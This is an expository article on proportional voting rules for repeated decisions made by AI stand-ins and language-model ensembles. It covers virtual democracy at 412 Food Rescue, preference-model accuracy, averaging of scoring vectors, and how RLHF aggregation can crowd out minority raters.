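# Proportional representation when AI models vote: virtual democracy and merging the outputs of several language models

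## Repeated decisions in which models cast the votes

Virtual democracy involves training a model of each person's preferences and letting the models vote. It suits organisations that face the same kind of choice too often to hold a ballot each time. A related problem arises when several language models have to produce one text or agree on one course of action. In both settings the same voters make one decision after another, so a voting method that favours one group can keep favouring it for thousands of decisions. Researchers in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that deals with voting, have studied how to share out such decisions fairly.

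### Two cases

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from grocery stores and other donors, which its volunteers drive to places such as shelters and food pantries. Dispatchers decide where each donation goes. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, and that dispatchers often chose the convenient option, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

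Lee and colleagues built a voting system to help decide who receives each donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each made a model of their own views on who should come first, based on factors such as travel time and neighbourhood poverty. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, the system adds up the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. The groups have unequal voting power. Lee and colleagues report that participants, when asked how to divide the votes, on average gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a paper from the same project, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) call such models "virtual voters". Few single donations matter much, but over months the choices together affect how recipients fare and how far volunteers have to drive.

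The second case is a proposal by Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, for a committee that has to draft a compromise document. Each member gets a language model instructed to work in as much of that member's view as possible. The models then write one text together, piece by piece, by each suggesting how it should continue and voting on which suggestion to add. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, mention a similar need in AI agents built from an ensemble of language models (several models whose outputs the system merges into one), which must combine the models' suggestions at every step of a task.

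### The common structure

Voting on a food donation and voting on a paragraph written by committee are problems with the same parts. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) defines them as follows.

There are n voters, and they stay the same throughout. A voter can be a person, a model of a person or group, or a language model in an ensemble. The voters face T rounds. Round j has its own set of alternatives, C_j, which may differ from the set in the round before. Each voter i casts an approval vote, which marks every alternative as acceptable or not; call the acceptable ones A_ij. The voting rule then chooses exactly one alternative, d_j. The choices from all the rounds make up the decision sequence D = (d_1, d_2, ..., d_T). A voter's satisfaction is a simple count:

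U_i = the number of rounds j in which d_j belongs to A_ij, that is, in which voter i approves the chosen alternative.

In the food case a round is a donation and the alternatives are the organisations that could take it. In the committee's document a round is the next piece of text and the alternatives are the possible continuations. (The system at 412 Food Rescue used full rankings. To fit it to this model, one could treat the recipients near the top of each ranking as approved.)

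AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, describes five friends who go out together once a week for five weeks. Three of them are always happy with a film. The other two never want a film, but both would go to an amusement park in the first three weeks. If the group picks the most popular activity each week, it sees five films, which gives the three film-goers a satisfaction count of 5 each and the other two 0. If the group goes to the amusement park in weeks one and three instead, the film-goers have at least 3 each and the other two have 2 each.

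The model ignores how strongly a voter approves of a choice and how much is at stake in each round. It also treats the rounds as separate questions, though Chandak and colleagues concede that in many applications they are not. Their partial answer is that voters who see each result before the next vote can adjust their votes. That seems good enough for food donations, where one day's choice has little effect on the next, but much less so for a text, where every sentence has to follow from the one before.

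### How one group can win every time

The obvious rule, taking the alternative with the most approvals in every round, can leave a large minority with almost no influence. In the standard example, given by Chandak and colleagues, 51% of the voters hold the same opinion in every round. They get their way in every decision, and the other 49% can at most break ties. With 100 voters and 100 rounds, 51 voters end with a satisfaction of 100 and the rest may well end with zero.

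A group can win every round without being a majority. Borodin and Lueger describe friends who choose a restaurant every week. A third of them always want the same pizza place, and the rest hate pizza but cannot agree on an alternative. If there are nine friends and the six who hate pizza each name a different restaurant, the pizza place wins every week with three votes, while each of the others gets one. The outcome under this rule depends on the size of the largest group that votes together. A rule that tends to follow that group in every round is called majoritarian, even if the group is not a majority.

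When a group can choose only one option, doing what most people want is a reasonable way to make any one of these decisions, but repeating it can cause problems. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that people choosing a decision rule for repeated use should judge it by how it treats them over the whole run of decisions. Repetition is probably more of a worry in virtual democracy than in an ordinary committee, where members change their minds or miss meetings. A model keeps applying the same preferences until somebody retrains it, so a bloc among the models can last as long as the system does.

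### From seats to decisions

Parliamentary elections had this problem long before models cast votes. Proportional representation, in its familiar form, gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, so a party with 30% of the vote gets about 30% of the seats. Sweden previously used the Block Vote, which Janson (2016) explains in *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods*. In a district with five seats, each voter named five candidates, and the five with the most votes won. Once parties began to organise in the late 19th century, the largest party tended to win every seat. If 51% of voters supported one party and all named its five candidates, that party would win all five seats. This is the same example that Chandak and colleagues give, with seats in place of rounds.

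One remedy was to let people vote for parties and divide the seats by formula, as in the method D'Hondt proposed in 1878. Most proportional systems today work similarly. Edvard Phragmén, a Swedish mathematician, and Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, instead wanted to keep approval ballots, on which a voter names any set of individual candidates, in no particular order and from any mixture of parties.

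Phragmén's method of 1894 treats each elected candidate as a load shared among the ballots naming that candidate, and fills each seat in turn so that the heaviest load on any ballot stays as small as possible. Thiele's method, published in 1895, gives a voter's second elected candidate less weight than the first, and the third less still. Neither method relies on party membership. Janson shows that both give the same result as D'Hondt's formula when voters divide neatly into parties. Sweden used a version of Thiele's method from 1909 to 1922, and Phragmén's still has a minor role in Swedish election law.

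Proportional representation can be extended from parliaments to repeated decisions by treating each round as a seat. If the alternatives and votes are the same in every round, the match is exact, so choosing between films and golf ten times is like dividing ten seats between a film party and a golf party. The match is looser when votes change from round to round. Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, notes that rules for electing a committee cannot be applied directly, because a rule that treated every option in every round as a candidate might elect two options for Monday and none for Tuesday. The adapted problem is called temporal voting or perpetual voting. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, write that its rules characteristically use past decisions to identify voters who have so far been dissatisfied.

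Only a series of decisions can be proportional in this sense. AIhub's summary gives the example of a group in which 30% always want to see a film and 70% always want to play golf. Over ten rounds, three films and seven games of golf would match the sizes of the two camps, but in a single round the group can only do one or the other. Phragmén's own method gives the first seat to the candidate named on the most ballots, as an ordinary count of approvals would, and minorities begin to gain only from the second seat on. Judging whether a minority is being treated unfairly therefore requires looking at the record of decisions, not just at one that went against it.

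The film-and-golf case is easy because the camps are fixed and each has one favourite. For such cases, *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a requirement called simple proportionality, which goes back to Martin Lackner's work of 2020. Under this requirement, each option must win a number of rounds proportional to its number of supporters. Real voters can agree on one decision and disagree on the next, and the same voter can belong to several overlapping groups, so what each group deserves must be defined more carefully.

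### Peters's argument for AI

Peters argues that this one model is a natural starting point for three uses of AI: virtual democracy, merging the outputs of language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to adjust language models. In that method, people compare possible responses to a prompt, a preference model learns from their comparisons, and its scores guide the language model's training.

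Peters illustrates the third use with emojis. Suppose 60% of the raters strongly dislike them and 40% enjoy them. If the developer combines the raters' opinions separately for each prompt, the 60% win every time, and all the combined judgments advise against emojis. A proportional method would treat each prompt as a round and each rater as a voter, and would track how each rater fared across prompts. About 40% of the combined judgments should then favour emojis. For this, the developer needs data linking each judgment to the person who made it. Even then, Peters warns, the proportionality might be lost in a later step, such as fitting the preference model.

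The argument for proportionality is strongest where voters differ in taste or values, and Peters recognizes that it weakens where there is a right answer. One hope for ensembles is that voting will reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), because models that are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. Peters writes that one might expect majoritarian rules to be more accurate for this purpose. This seems right, because if three models give the correct date of a battle and a fourth gives a wrong one, no reader wants the wrong date a quarter of the time. Many tasks involve both kinds of disagreement, and Peters leaves open what proportionality should mean when raters judge partly on correctness and partly on preference.

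Support for the three uses was also uneven in 2024. For virtual democracy, Peters could cite an experiment with Chandak and Goel, which the article describes as preliminary evidence, while the use for language models was still only a proposal.

### What the rule knows when it decides

How well a rule can share out decisions depends on how much information it has about future rounds. Chandak and colleagues distinguish three settings.

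An online rule decides each round using only the current votes and what happened in earlier rounds. Food donations require such a rule because nobody knows in the morning what the stores will offer in the afternoon. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) study another online system in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, where people vote for themselves when they can and a model trained on their preferences votes when they are absent. Borodin and Lueger add that even when the questions are known in advance, the votes may not be, because people may want to give their models new instructions as their opinions change.

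A semi-online rule is also given the total number of rounds in advance. This would be the case for an ensemble that has to write a report of exactly 40 paragraphs, voting on one paragraph at a time. The rule cannot use the models' proposals for later paragraphs, but it can ration influence across the report, for instance by giving every voter the same budget at the start and setting the price of a paragraph so that the money covers all 40.

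An offline rule has all the votes before it makes any decisions. Teh's example is an AI assistant that plans a week of group activities after each person has said which ones they would enjoy on each day. The votes could also come from models of the participants' preferences. The plan can still be unfair, because the same majority may get its choice every day if the assistant picks each day's most popular activity.

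Knowing the later votes in advance matters most for groups whose agreement does not last. For example, a third of the voters might agree with one another in the first three of nine rounds and disagree after that. An offline rule has the votes from all nine rounds, so it can give these voters a decision they share while they still agree. An online rule does not have the later votes. If it favors the larger bloc at first and leaves compensating the smaller group until later, there may be no later alternative that pleases more than one member of that group.

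Online rules do have an advantage, though. Chandak and colleagues point out that an online rule cannot depend on which round will be the last, so any guarantee it meets has to hold after every round. An offline plan only has to be fair by the end, so it could leave everything the minority likes to Saturday and Sunday. If the group then went home on Thursday, the minority would have had none of the things it likes.

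## Predicting how a person would vote

In virtual democracy, a model of each person predicts their votes, usually from a few dozen answers they gave in advance. If the predictions are wrong, a voting rule can divide the decisions perfectly among the models and still be unfair to the people they represent.

### From answers to votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) set out the method that the food-donation project at 412 Food Rescue built on. The designers first describe every alternative by a list of features. Lee and colleagues used eight, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty, the number of clients a recipient organisation serves and the number of weeks since its last donation. They picked features that had reliable data and that donors, volunteers and others had often mentioned in earlier interviews. They left out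 the organisation's type and address because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers.

Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions. In each question, they chose which of two made-up recipients with random features should get the donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

From these answers a computer estimates the person's scoring vector, which is a list of weights on the features. An alternative's score is the weighted sum of its features:

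score(x) = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + ... + θ_d x_d

Here x_1 to x_d are the features of alternative x, and θ_1 to θ_d are the person's weights. Nobody answers with perfect consistency, so the model also needs an element of chance. Both projects used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which belongs to a family called random utility models. It assumes that a person's liking for an alternative at any moment is its score plus a random error from a normal distribution. If each error has a variance of 1/2, the probability that the person chooses x over z is

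P(x over z) = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 69% and a lead of 2 gives 98%. The Plackett–Luce model, a common alternative, assumes errors with a slightly different distribution and produces a similar curve.

Suppose a food pantry director has weights of −0.4 on travel time, 0.3 on poverty and 0.1 on weeks since the last donation, while a volunteer driver has weights of −0.8, 0.1 and 0 for the same factors. A donation comes in, and three organisations could take it.

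| Recipient | Travel time (tens of minutes) | Poverty rate (tens of percentage points) | Weeks since last donation | Director's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The director's model ranks B first, then A, then C. It gives a 69% chance that the director would choose B over A if asked, because B leads by 0.5. The driver's model ranks A first, then C, then B.

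The computer estimates the weights from the person's answers. It looks for the scoring vector that makes those answers most probable, by maximising the sum of log Φ(score of the chosen alternative − score of the rejected one) over all the questions. Noothigattu and colleagues note that this function is concave, so standard methods can find its maximum efficiently.

Finally, a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The food system uses the Borda count, in which each voter gives m − k points to the alternative in position k out of m. With three recipients, first place earns two points and second place one. A gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1, so A comes first.

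Lee and colleagues also let people set the weights by hand. Participants could then look at both models, with examples of the decisions each would make, and choose the one that represented them better. This lets people object to a model before it votes for them, which an accuracy test alone does not do.

### Three early systems

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma has two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing a group of pedestrians. The outcomes differ in how many and what kinds of characters die, whether they are in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The data covered 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 respondents.

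But that is only about 14 comparisons per person, and each model had 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 voters and ten features. Models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences in 84.3% of decisions, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. The researchers could not run this test on the real data, because nobody knew what the 1.3 million respondents would have chosen together. Chandak and colleagues considered the individual models too inaccurate, so they used one model per country as the voters in their experiment.

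Noothigattu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model could also learn from other people's answers. This probably helps most people. But when someone has given few answers, such a method relies more on what is typical, which could make their unusual views look more ordinary than they are.

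The Moral Machine system averaged the individual models' scoring vectors in advance instead of holding a vote among the models for each decision. A car in an emergency has no time to run a million models.

Noothigattu and colleagues summarise work by Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and estimated a single weight for each type. If one type has a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, a random person should prefer the first about nine times in ten. The weights only break ties between plans that give kidneys to the largest possible number of patients. No vote takes place, so the method is related to virtual democracy more than it is an example of it. Noothigattu and colleagues also object to how the method uses the weights,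 because 90% of people choosing to give a kidney to a younger patient over an older one does not imply that society values treating the younger patient nine times as much.

The food project is the closest of the three to full virtual democracy, because it has a separate model for each person and a vote for every donation. It was very small. Lee and colleagues began with 23 participants, and 15 completed all the individual sessions. In slides for a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026) charts the models' accuracy for 14 voters, only two of them donors. Kahng and colleagues put the models' average accuracy at about 90% on pairwise comparisons. When Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on past donations, it spread the food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without longer journeys.

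The clients who eat the food were among the people most affected, but they did not take part and so had no models. This was partly because 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues attribute this to relying on volunteers, and planned to recruit more people from minorities in the next stage.

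### Why the food system uses the Borda count

Even a model with 90% accuracy makes many mistakes when it ranks hundreds of organisations. Kahng and colleagues therefore looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

In the Mallows model, each voter has a true ranking, and the prediction is a random distortion of it. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φ^k, where k is the number of pairs of alternatives that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, the predictions are nearly always right, and when it equals 1, every ranking is equally likely to be predicted. For two alternatives next to each other in the true ranking, the chance of getting their order right is 1/(1 + φ).

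Under these assumptions they prove that the Borda count is robust. If one alternative beats another by a large enough margin in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors will reverse their order is at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters. ε can be any small positive number, but a smaller ε requires a larger margin. With ε = 0.5 and 20 voters, the chance is at most about one in a million. Independent errors tend to cancel out because the Borda count adds up many small contributions.

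Rules based on pairwise majorities can fail much more easily. These rules ask, for every pair of alternatives, which one most voters prefer, and follow those majorities whenever they form a consistent order. Kahng and colleagues give an example that works like this. Out of 100 voters, 52 rank X first and Y second, while the other 48 rank Y first and X last, with eight other alternatives in between. X has the majority against Y. Now suppose the models confuse neighbouring alternatives 10% of the time. About five of the 52 voters will appear to prefer Y, but hardly any of the 48 will appear to prefer X, because for them the two are so far apart. Y now wins by roughly 53 to 47. The Borda count has no such problem here, since Y leads by 848 points to 468 on the true rankings and a few swaps make little difference. (It also picks Y over the true majority's favourite, which some people would count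 against it.)

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals for noise levels φ up to 0.3 when all the voters' true rankings came from the same distribution. At higher noise levels, reversals became rarer as the margin grew. The same pattern held when 70% of the true rankings clustered around one order and 30% around its exact opposite.

That last simulation shows why the result should not reassure minorities. The result concerns whether the predicted election matches the real one. If the Borda count would follow the 70% on people's true preferences, then following them on the predictions counts as a success, even if it happens in every round. The theorem applies to one decision at a time and does not cover how satisfaction adds up over a series.

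It also assumes that every voter's predictions are equally noisy and that the errors are independent. Both assumptions can fail for a minority. If the features leave out something that one group cares about, the models of its members will all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more models will not cancel the error.

### When people change their answers

The methods described so far assume that each person has a fixed "true" ranking for the model to recover. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The 30 participants in the first study and 82 in the second could attend up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions in each. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to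 recognise.

People almost always gave the same answer each time they faced an easy question. In the second study, they made their own more usual choice at least 99% of the time on each of the three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. In one controversial question, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. Answers to this question split 53 to 47, and individuals often switched sides. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though some did so far more than others.

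Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the unstable answers. Participants in the second study had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable when people took longer to respond or found the question harder.

These results limit how accurate a prediction can be. If a person makes the same choice 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will be right 86% of the time, and no model that knows only the question can do better. An average of 90% over random pairs may be close to the best possible on some questions and well short of it on others. It also matters which questions the model gets wrong. The voting rule has little effect in easy cases, where everyone agrees, and the most effect in controversial ones, where people's answers are least stable.

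Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to different sessions by the same person and found that the models' predictions differed significantly. The model that represents a person might therefore depend on the day they answered the survey.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out when a system combines many voters. That is plausible for 1.3 million respondents, but much less so for a minority of three people in a group of 20. Boerstler and colleagues did not measure how far the combined judgments of a whole group shift between sessions. Answers can also change because people have thought about a dilemma and come to a new view, rather than from noise. These people want their model to reflect the new view, which is why Lee and colleagues let people retrain theirs.

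Choosing each question in light of the earlier answers might avoid wasting questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit depends on whether the assumptions about the person's preferences are sound and on how much their answers vary. A method that accepts an early answer and doesn't ask again may miss that the person would have answered differently the next day.

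### Language models as stand-ins

A scoring vector can express only preferences about features that somebody has listed and measured. This is workable for food donations but hard for policy proposals or pieces of text. A language model can read the proposal itself. To make the model stand in for a person, developers can describe the person's views in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the person's answers.

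*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes two projects of this kind. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained language models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could later take part in collective decisions. Jarrett and colleagues use language models to contribute to a group decision on each person's behalf. According to *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), Jarrett and colleagues consider a stand-in good if the procedure reaches an equivalent outcome with it as with the real person. This standard resembles Kahng and colleagues' test and can miss the same errors. If a minority voter would have lost anyway, a model can get that person's views entirely wrong without changing the outcome.

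Yang and colleagues compared language models with real voters. In an earlier experiment, 180 university students in Zurich had voted on which of 24 city projects to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave the same list of projects and the same instructions to 180 copies of GPT-4 Turbo and of Meta's LLaMA-2. In some runs, each copy also received a description based on one student's survey answers, for example that the student lived in the north of the city, cared strongly about transport and did not mind what a project cost.

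Yang and colleagues compared each model's ballot with the student's by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Two ballots of five projects that have three in common would score 3/7, or 43%. The descriptions made the models' votes more like the students' votes and reduced some of their biases. But the order of the projects on the list and the voting method affected the results. Asking the models to reason about their interests first did not make them more accurate. The researchers also found a trade-off between accuracy and variety when they adjusted the randomness of the models' output, and they warn that voting by language models may produce less diverse outcomes.

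Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate a current one would be. Lazar and Manuali wrote in 2025 that it was not yet feasible to build language models that reliably predict a person's judgments, but they had surveyed the literature mainly in mid-2024, so their conclusion may also be out of date. Accurate predictions for a whole population would not be enough, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the totals, and a proportional rule depends on who wanted what. This caveat applies to the work of Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, which, according to Yang and colleagues, suggests that language models can help to predict the preferences of everyone taking part more accurately than a random sample does.

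Predictions may be less accurate for people with minority views. Yang and colleagues cite research by Abdurahman and colleagues in which language models resembled a single person from a rich, educated Western society more than a varied group of participants. Lazar and Manuali point out that when models summarize, they tend to reproduce what many people said and miss unusual contributions. This evidence is indirect, since neither finding is about how well a model predicts an individual's vote, and more detailed information about each person might correct much of the problem.

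A system can have high overall accuracy and still predict a minority's votes poorly. Suppose it predicts 95% of votes correctly for the nine-tenths of people in the majority and 55% for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 91%, but for the minority it is barely better than a coin toss when there are two options. Anyone who plans to use a proportional rule with predicted votes should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group, especially on the questions where the groups disagree.

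### Lazar and Manuali's objection

Lazar and Manuali think that a language model should not represent a citizen in formal democratic decisions even if its predictions are good. One of their reasons is that people develop civic virtues by taking part in politics, and cannot develop them by delegating that role to a machine.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that a prediction treats a person's preferences as fixed. Asking people again from time to time would partly address this, but it would not replace meeting opponents and seeing the issue from their side, which can change people's minds. Political argument also brings out information that nobody had put in a survey, and it sometimes produces proposals that nobody had thought of. Models that only extrapolate from existing views would miss both. Some decision rule also still has to combine the models' votes, and Lazar and Manuali doubt that the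 losing side would have good reason to accept the result.

The best reply is that without the models, a busy dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue would have decided alone, and nobody was going to hold a public debate about every donation. For decisions like these, predicted votes give donors, volunteers and recipients more influence than they had before. People can still debate which features should count, how many votes each group gets and when to retrain the models. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that values such as equality matter much more when a state uses its coercive power than when a group sets conversational rules for chatbots. They call representation by AI agents an experiment worth running, though they conclude that on first principles it seems a bad idea.

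The point about losers can also be answered. Lazar and Manuali's complaint about opaque procedures is strongest where a language model itself merges everyone's opinions into one statement. In virtual democracy, the votes can be combined by a published formula that anybody can check, and they grant that such formulas have this advantage. They also observe that people in a persistent minority have less reason to accept the outcome of a fair vote they lose. A proportional rule is meant for that situation, because under it the minority can see a record of decisions that went its way.

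The reply seems convincing for frequent, routine decisions with modest stakes, but not for elections or laws, where taking part is much of the point. It is also weak because it relies on a record of how often the models' choices won, which the losers have reason to accept only if the models voted as the losers would have.

### What a proportional rule cannot correct

Suppose ten people share out food donations, and three of them think homeless shelters should come first. The survey doesn't show the type of organisation, because it isn't one of the features, so the three can't express this view. Their models learn instead that they like short journeys, as the other seven do. In each of the next ten rounds, the choice is between a nearby pantry and a distant shelter. All ten models approve of the pantry, so it wins every time. The system records a satisfaction of 10 for each of the three, although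 their actual satisfaction is zero.

No voting rule could have prevented this, because the votes contained no sign of disagreement, and a proportional rule guarantees shares only to groups that are visible in the votes. Baharav and colleagues found that the voters' scoring vectors were fairly similar in three real datasets, including the Moral Machine and the food project. Those people may really have agreed. But a short list of features and a small number of participants would also make voters look more alike than they are, and the scoring vectors alone cannot show which explanation is right.

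Random errors can also make a united group look divided in the predicted votes. This matters because some guarantees of proportionality cover only groups that agree in every round. Suppose five people always want the same thing, and each person's model predicts their vote correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all five predictions are right is 0.9^5, or 59%, in a given round and about 0.5% in ten consecutive rounds.

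Errors also distort the record of past decisions that many proportional rules rely on. If a model wrongly predicts that a person approves of the winner, the rule will overestimate that person's satisfaction and may then favour somebody else. If a group receives 30 rounds out of 100 based on its predicted approvals, and only 80% of those approvals are real, the average member will be happy with 24 of the 30.

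The voting rule itself can't fix this problem. An organisation could ask some of the voters in each group for their real votes every few weeks and compare these with the predictions. Where the two differ, it could retrain the models or add a missing feature. It would first have to build models for people who never had one, like the pantry clients in Pittsburgh.

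## Combining everyone's preferences into one fixed rule

A virtual democracy's designers can merge everyone's preferences once and apply the resulting rule to every case, instead of holding a vote in each round. The Moral Machine system does this with an averaged scoring vector. A fixed rule like this takes little compute to run, and anyone can look up its weights and check how they apply to a case. But it doesn't track who lost in earlier rounds, so it can't make up for those losses later, and whatever share a minority gets has to come from the weights.

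### Averaging the scoring vectors

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects a minority in a population with two groups. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within a group has the same scoring vector. Each vector is scaled to length 1, which leaves every ranking unchanged because all its weights are multiplied by the same positive number. The average is then α times the minority's vector plus 1 − α times the majority's. The result below assumes that both groups report their preferences truthfully.

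The calculation starts with how often two scoring vectors agree. A vector θ ranks alternative x above alternative z if θ · (x − z) is positive, so only the direction of the difference x − z matters. Feffer and colleagues assume that the alternatives come from a spherically symmetric distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. Now look at the plane that contains both vectors. Each vector's preference flips along a line at right angles to it. If the vectors are at an angle φ, the two lines also cross at φ, and the vectors disagree when the difference falls in either of two opposite wedges of that angle. Together these wedges take up 2φ of the full circle of 2π, so

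share of comparisons on which the vectors agree = (π − φ)/π.

Vectors at a right angle agree on half of all comparisons, and opposite vectors never agree.

The average lies between the two groups' vectors. It sides with both groups whenever they agree, so the majority loses only those disputes that the minority wins. If δ is the angle between the majority's vector and the average, the majority loses a share δ/π of all comparisons. The groups disagree on a share φ/π. Dividing one by the other gives

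minority's share of the disputes = δ/φ, where tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0° | none |

The minority always wins less than its 30%, and its share shrinks as the groups disagree more. At 180° the minority's vector is the reverse of the majority's, so the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's vector. This average points in the same direction as the majority's vector, and only direction affects a ranking, so the minority has no effect on the result.

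Real groups are less uniform than this. Feffer and colleagues chose the two-group case to isolate the effect of averaging, and they argue that the problem persists when opinions vary within each group.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average makes things worse. With two uniform groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. If a single draw sets a permanent rule, this is hardly a compromise, because there is a 70% chance that the majority wins every dispute from then on. If the system draws a new person in each round, each group's share of the decisions approaches its share of the population over time.

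Economists have long objected that random dictatorship depends too much on luck and is unsuitable for major decisions. The objection is weaker for a long series of small decisions. A 30% minority would usually decide between 270 and 330 of 1,000 rounds, but with only ten rounds it would have about a 3% chance of deciding none.

### Pooled training

Many systems never build a model of each person. Their developers put everyone's answers into one dataset and train a single model on it, which is how reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works. The preference model gives each possible response a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z is

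exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

Training fits these scores to all the recorded choices, regardless of who made which choice.

In Peters's emoji example, with raters split 60 to 40 against emojis, the response without emojis wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, and the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. These scores still contain some information about the minority, because nearly unanimous raters would have produced a much larger gap. That information is lost in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to get the highest score it can, which it does by never using an emoji.

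Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a lead of any size has this effect. If opposition to emojis rises from 49% to 51%, the model goes from always using them to never using them.

Developers normally soften this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model used emojis half the time. With β = 1, the trained model would leave them out 60% of the time, which matches the raters exactly. With β = 0.1, it would leave them out 98% of the time. A pooled system can therefore be proportional, but only if the penalty strength and starting model happen to be right for it.

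When there are more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them in the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this in 2024, and Kim and colleagues give their own proof. So without a penalty, pooled training amounts to choosing the Borda winner for every prompt.

In a survey that Peters quotes, Casper and colleagues report that raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, and that current methods treat the disagreements as noise. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several raters rank the responses to each prompt and that the developer combine their rankings before training. Peters objects that this still settles each prompt separately, so the emoji minority gains nothing. In the experiment with Chandak and Goel, a single model trained on everyone's answers was also more majoritarian than proportional voting among separate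 models.

### Learning proportional shares from pooled data

Kim and colleagues keep the usual kind of data but change what the developer does with it. They want the trained model to give each response with a probability close to the share of raters who like that response best. This doesn't require labels saying which group each rater belongs to, which is an advantage because most preference datasets have none.

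However, pairwise comparisons do not reveal those shares. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is tied. Every pair would also be tied if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The comparison data are identical in the two cases, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and A is nobody's favourite in the second.

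Comparisons do provide an upper limit. If only 30% of raters prefer A to its strongest rival, no more than 30% can like A best. Call this limit u_i for response i. Kim and colleagues give each response the probability

u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_M),

where M is the number of responses. With two responses this is exactly proportional, so the model would use emojis 40% of the time. In the three-way tie every limit is one half and every response gets a probability of one third. A group of half the raters then gets two-thirds of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, so for three responses two-thirds is the best possible guarantee. For 20 responses the ceiling is a tenth.

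Proportionality also conflicts with the popular majority principle that a response that beats every other one in a pairwise majority vote should always be chosen. A method that follows this principle gives groups outside the majority no representation. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts gradually from one goal to the other, and their experiments show what is lost in the shift.

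One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film that standard training chose beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but at least one group got none of its share. At the fully proportional setting, the win rate fell to 60%, but the worst-served group got 49% of its share.

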